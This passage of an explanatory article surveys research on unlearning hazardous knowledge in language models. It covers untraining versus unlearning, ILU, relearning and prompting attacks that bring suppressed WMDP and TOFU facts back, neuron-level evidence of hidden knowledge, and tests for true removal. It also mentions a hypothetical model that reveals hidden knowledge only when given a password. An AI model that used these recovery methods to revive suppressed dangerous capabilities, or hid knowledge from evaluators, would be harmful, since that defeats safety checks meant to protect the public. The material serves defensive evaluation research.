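$$\text{untraining: }\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: }\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 virology papers and the forget set contains 100 of them. Successful untraining produces a model like one trained on the other 9,900, which probably still knows virology, whereas successful unlearning produces a model like one trained on none of the 10,000. A test for whether the 100 papers were in the training data might show that untraining worked, but it wouldn't detect what the model learned from the other 9,900.

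Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of training data, with the result judged against a retrained model. They object to using the term for goals set by a policy, such as making a model safe. For instance, a developer who wants to prevent bomb-making must decide whether to block only detailed instructions or also a good deal of chemistry, and no list of training examples settles that. They classify NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation, and regard WMDP as a test of suppressed capabilities.

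The two proposals use the term "unlearning" in almost opposite ways. Triantafillou and colleagues use it for removing hazardous knowledge and call deleting one person's records "untraining." Yoon and colleagues treat deleting one person's records as the central case of machine unlearning and would give the removal of hazardous knowledge another name.

Baracaldo's usage fits the first proposal better. Her team's work on hazardous knowledge uses a sample of biology and cybersecurity texts to represent whole subjects, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by unlearning. Neither that work nor her team's reduction of toxic output would qualify under the stricter definition from Yoon and colleagues, because both aim to change what the model can or will do. Yoon and colleagues would accept a qualified term such as "behavior unlearning" if researchers say what they are promising and test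 for it. Casper's usage varies too. *Deep Ignorance* refers to "capability suppression" and puts "unlearning" in quotation marks.

A better word would not show whether the knowledge is gone, but Triantafillou and colleagues' definition suggests a way to check. It compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the subject, though they explicitly leave aside the difference between deleting knowledge and suppressing it. Yoon and colleagues add that the two models should be compared again after further training, to see whether the knowledge returns only in the unlearned one. For biological threats, the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* come close to being models that never saw the subject, and O'Brien and colleagues released them partly so that others could test unlearning methods, which could include Baracaldo's.

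## Experiments on whether unlearned knowledge is removed or suppressed

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Baracaldo co-wrote, tests whether unlearned knowledge returns after further training. The researchers made Zephyr-7B unlearn the WMDP biology material with NPO or RMU, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. The model regained much of its score on the biology questions, although the new training data had nothing to do with biology. They write that existing methods remove unwanted knowledge only "temporarily".

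They fine-tuned the model on six tasks: solving the mathematics problems, sorting news articles by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, working out what a pronoun refers to, and spotting questions that mean the same thing. RMU had cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 32%. During fine-tuning, accuracy rose back to an average of 58% across the six tasks, measured at three points in each training run.

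### How ILU resists later training

Their remedy is invariant LLM unlearning, or ILU. It borrows from a technique for training models whose predictions hold up across different kinds of data, and treats future fine-tuning as one more kind. ILU adds a penalty to an ordinary unlearning objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual NPO or RMU objective, including its retain set. D is a fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, held at 1. The gradient measures how much the loss on D changes when the output is scaled slightly. Suppose scaling it up by 10% lowers the loss on mathematics problems from 2.00 to 1.95. The slope is about −0.5, so the penalty is 0.25λ. When no small rescaling would lower the loss, the penalty is zero, and training on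 D should change the model less.

A developer can't know what others will later train the model on, but Wang and colleagues found that using one dataset, the school mathematics problems, protected against all six tasks. Using three datasets worked no better. Using the forget set as D worked less well, probably because the penalty then trained the model to do well on the material it was supposed to forget.

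The penalty concerns only the scale of the output, while fine-tuning can move billions of weights in any direction, so the formula guarantees very little and the evidence for ILU comes from experiments. In one, Wang and colleagues compared the direction unlearning had moved the weights with the direction later training moved them. After NPO, later training partly reversed the change, with a cosine of −0.41 (−1 would be an exact reversal). With ILU the cosine was 0.09, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

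The table shows their main results converted to accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores about 25%. For the last column, they trained each unlearned model once on 60 samples from the forget set.

| Zephyr-7B | After unlearning | Average during unrelated fine-tuning | After training on forget-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
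| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The paper reports a 23% average improvement over RMU, meaning 23 percentage points, the difference between 58% and 35%. ILU achieved this without making the model noticeably worse at learning the six tasks. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ILU resisted fine-tuning as well as TAR, an earlier method that simulates attacks during training, and took about two hours compared with TAR's 124.

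ILU was weaker when the new data came from the forget set. Sixty samples restored a model unlearned with plain RMU to its original accuracy. With ILU, they restored 14 of the 32 percentage points that unlearning had removed. Wang and colleagues also tested a rival method designed to resist this attack, which held accuracy to 40%.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so the ILU model's 46% may reflect recovered test-taking skill along with, or instead of, recovered biology knowledge. An experiment on BBC news articles gives clearer evidence that knowledge survived. After fine-tuning on the pronoun task, a model unlearned with NPO could again reproduce the articles almost as well as before unlearning. A model unlearned with ILU stayed at zero on reproducing their wording but still scored 48.7 on questions about their content, compared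 with 65.0 for the NPO model.

An outside test of released ILU models found that more knowledge returned. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project from a BlueDot Impact course, used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that originally scored 73.2% on the biology questions. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the score of the version unlearned with RMU and ILU from 34.0% to 57.8%, and that of a version unlearned with RMU alone from 28.1% to 69.5%. The two versions came from different developers, so the comparison is rough. In a sample of the answers recovered by another technique, the model's reasoning supported the right choice in only 40–47% of cases.

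These results show stronger suppression rather than removal, since mathematics problems can't teach a model virology. ILU is still useful for a developer whose customers will fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, because it makes the unlearned knowledge less likely to return by accident.

### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

Training on the forget set is harder to interpret, since a passage may contain the answer to a test question. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger published a method that avoids this problem in 2024. They divide the facts a model should have lost into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on the first group and test it on the second.

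Suppose a model has unlearned the years of 1,000 historical events. Training it on 800 of those dates makes it more likely to answer questions about dates again, but doesn't teach it the other 200, because the year of a treaty can't be worked out from the year of an earthquake. If the model then gets most of the other 200 right, unlearning must have suppressed those dates rather than removed them. If they had been removed, the model would answer but get most of them wrong.

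Roger describes the experiments in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. Besides dates, he and Deeb used general-knowledge questions divided by subject, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and random birthdays that they had first taught the models. They tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. For facts the models had learned in their original training, fine-tuning on some of them restored accuracy on the others to 88% of its level before unlearning. Even unlearning strong enough to start damaging the models reduced the recovered accuracy by much less than half.

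A commenter on the post suggested that the test may be too strict, because even if everything about Harry Potter were removed, the shape of the gap left behind might let the model recover the rest after a little training on the books. Roger doubted that such a gap would be safe, because an attacker might be able to exploit it too.

The test can also be too lenient. It relies on fine-tuning to bring out any knowledge left in the model, so a method that blocks fine-tuning could pass while leaving the knowledge intact. Roger gives the example of a model that reveals its hidden knowledge only to someone with a password. This problem matters for ILU because ILU is designed to resist fine-tuning. A low score on the second group of facts would be stronger evidence of removal if the same model had learned the first group normally.

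### Near-perfect scores on invented authors

Persistent questioning alone sometimes brings unlearned facts back. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which Microsoft Research presented on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. They taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model about TOFU's 200 invented authors, then tried six methods of making it forget some of them.

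Four of the methods (NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU) change the weights. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt, so they are guardrails. TOFU's "forget quality" score compares the model's behaviour with that of a model that was not trained on information about the authors in question, and the best score is 1.

In the recovery tests, a second language model prompted the first with 40 questions about two of the authors, using eight styles and trying again when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

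| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

SimNPO scored an almost perfect 0.999, yet about three-quarters of the attempts to recover the facts succeeded. The two guardrails had largely failed at forgetting once the list of authors grew, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the recovery tests.

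The recovery rates are probably less reliable than they look. An attempt counted as a success if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a person checked ten replies, the judge had been wrong about three, and in two of those it had counted a wrong answer as a recovery. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and answered Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the surname. Gupta and colleagues compare the recovery rates with those of the model before unlearning. A comparison with a model never trained on text about the two authors would show how many recoveries were good guesses.

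The form of the question strongly affected how much knowledge was recovered. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, between 45% and 70% depending on the method, which suggests that a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP may understate what a model still knows. Plain questions in seven other languages revealed the answer only 2.95% of the time, but replies were scored by how many words they shared with the reference answer, which could miss correct replies in Arabic or Japanese script.

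### Looking inside unlearned models

Researchers can also look for suppressed knowledge in a model's internal calculations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using publicly released models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. Both were at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Shone as a fellow. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

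According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, instead of asking it to choose a letter from A to D. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual test, which is the score expected from guessing.

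A single model has about 460,000 neurons, the small units that do its calculations. In several models, Shone and Dunlap restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the lost answers ranked first again. An attacker without the original model couldn't do this, because the restored settings come from that model. But the result is persuasive evidence that unlearning had suppressed those answers rather than removed them, since so few neurons are unlikely to have stored all those facts themselves.

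They also found two ways in which unlearned models suppress answers. With some methods, text about cybersecurity triggers noise that disrupts the model's calculations. With others, including NPO and TAR, the answer seems to form partway through the model and then be suppressed by the last layers. TAR resisted fine-tuning as well as ILU did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so good resistance to later training does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

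### Evidence for lasting removal

Some evidence suggests that unlearning can do more than suppress knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) counts forgetting as reversible if brief training, on no more data than the forget set contained, nearly restores the original score. Most of the forgetting studied was reversible. For example, one method cut a six-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71.0%, and relearning raised it to about 77%. But the researchers also found a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that left the model's other abilities intact. A longer attack might still reverse it.

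Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report robust unlearning of WMDP facts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Before each change to the weights, their method identifies and cancels patterns that many texts share, so that the change affects mainly the targeted fact. If that fact is that Paris is the capital of France, the change should act on "Paris" and spare the general idea of a capital city.

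*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation of why unlearned knowledge usually comes back. Ordinary unlearning breaks the link between a question and its answer but leaves in place the structure that produced the answer. Later training can reconnect the two more easily than it can build something new.

One response is to keep dangerous knowledge separate from the beginning. Anthropic's *Selective gradient masking* (2025) describes a training method in which dangerous material changes only designated weights, which the developer can later delete. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after ordinary unlearning. In later work with AE Studio, Anthropic gave each category of dual-use knowledge its own removable module, but it calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. Both methods require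 the developer to plan for removal before training, so neither could serve as Baracaldo's patch for a finished model.

### Results that would count as removal

Recovery tests can make removed knowledge look suppressed, or suppressed knowledge look removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that many of these tests add information to the model, which makes it hard to tell old knowledge from new. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about one popular kind of attack. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard set of tests reliably distinguishes suppression from removal.

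The choice of models and facts also limits the evidence. The experiments above mostly used models of three to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. TOFU's authors are invented, and a model learns about them during brief fine-tuning, whereas it learns hazardous biology from many documents over a long training run. Removing knowledge of an invented author may therefore be easier. WMDP is only a proxy for dangerous ability.

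The most exact rule for a successful result comes from a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. A model passes only if

$$V_{p,a,h}\le\epsilon_p,\qquad Q_h\ge\eta,\qquad D_h\le\kappa$$

V is the amount of unwanted knowledge that testers can still find by route p, using attack a, at time h after unlearning. Q is the model's performance on what it should keep, and D is the amount of unintended change. All three conditions must hold for every route, attack and time in the test plan. The testers must set the limits ε, η and κ before judging the results. A model that scores 26% on the day of unlearning and 58% after a routine update would fail if the limit were 30%.

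For hazardous knowledge, the natural way to set the limit for V is to test a control model of the same size that never saw the subject, such as the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Strong evidence of removal would then consist of these results, from a model that has kept its other abilities:

- Before any attack, the unlearned model does no better than the control on multiple-choice questions, on written answers, or in the probabilities it gives to the full text of each answer.
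- After both models train on one group of facts, the unlearned model does no better than the control on a second, independent group.
- The unlearned model is no better than the control at working out a lost fact from related ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that such inference can undo unlearning even when the fact itself seems to have gone.
- The two models relearn the subject at the same speed, from related or unrelated data, even when testers use training methods that the developer did not prepare for.

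Relearning speed is the hardest of these tests to pass with a narrow defence. If the control needs 5,000 training steps to reach 50% on the biology questions and the unlearned model needs only 300, then unlearning didn't remove most of what the model had learned about biology.
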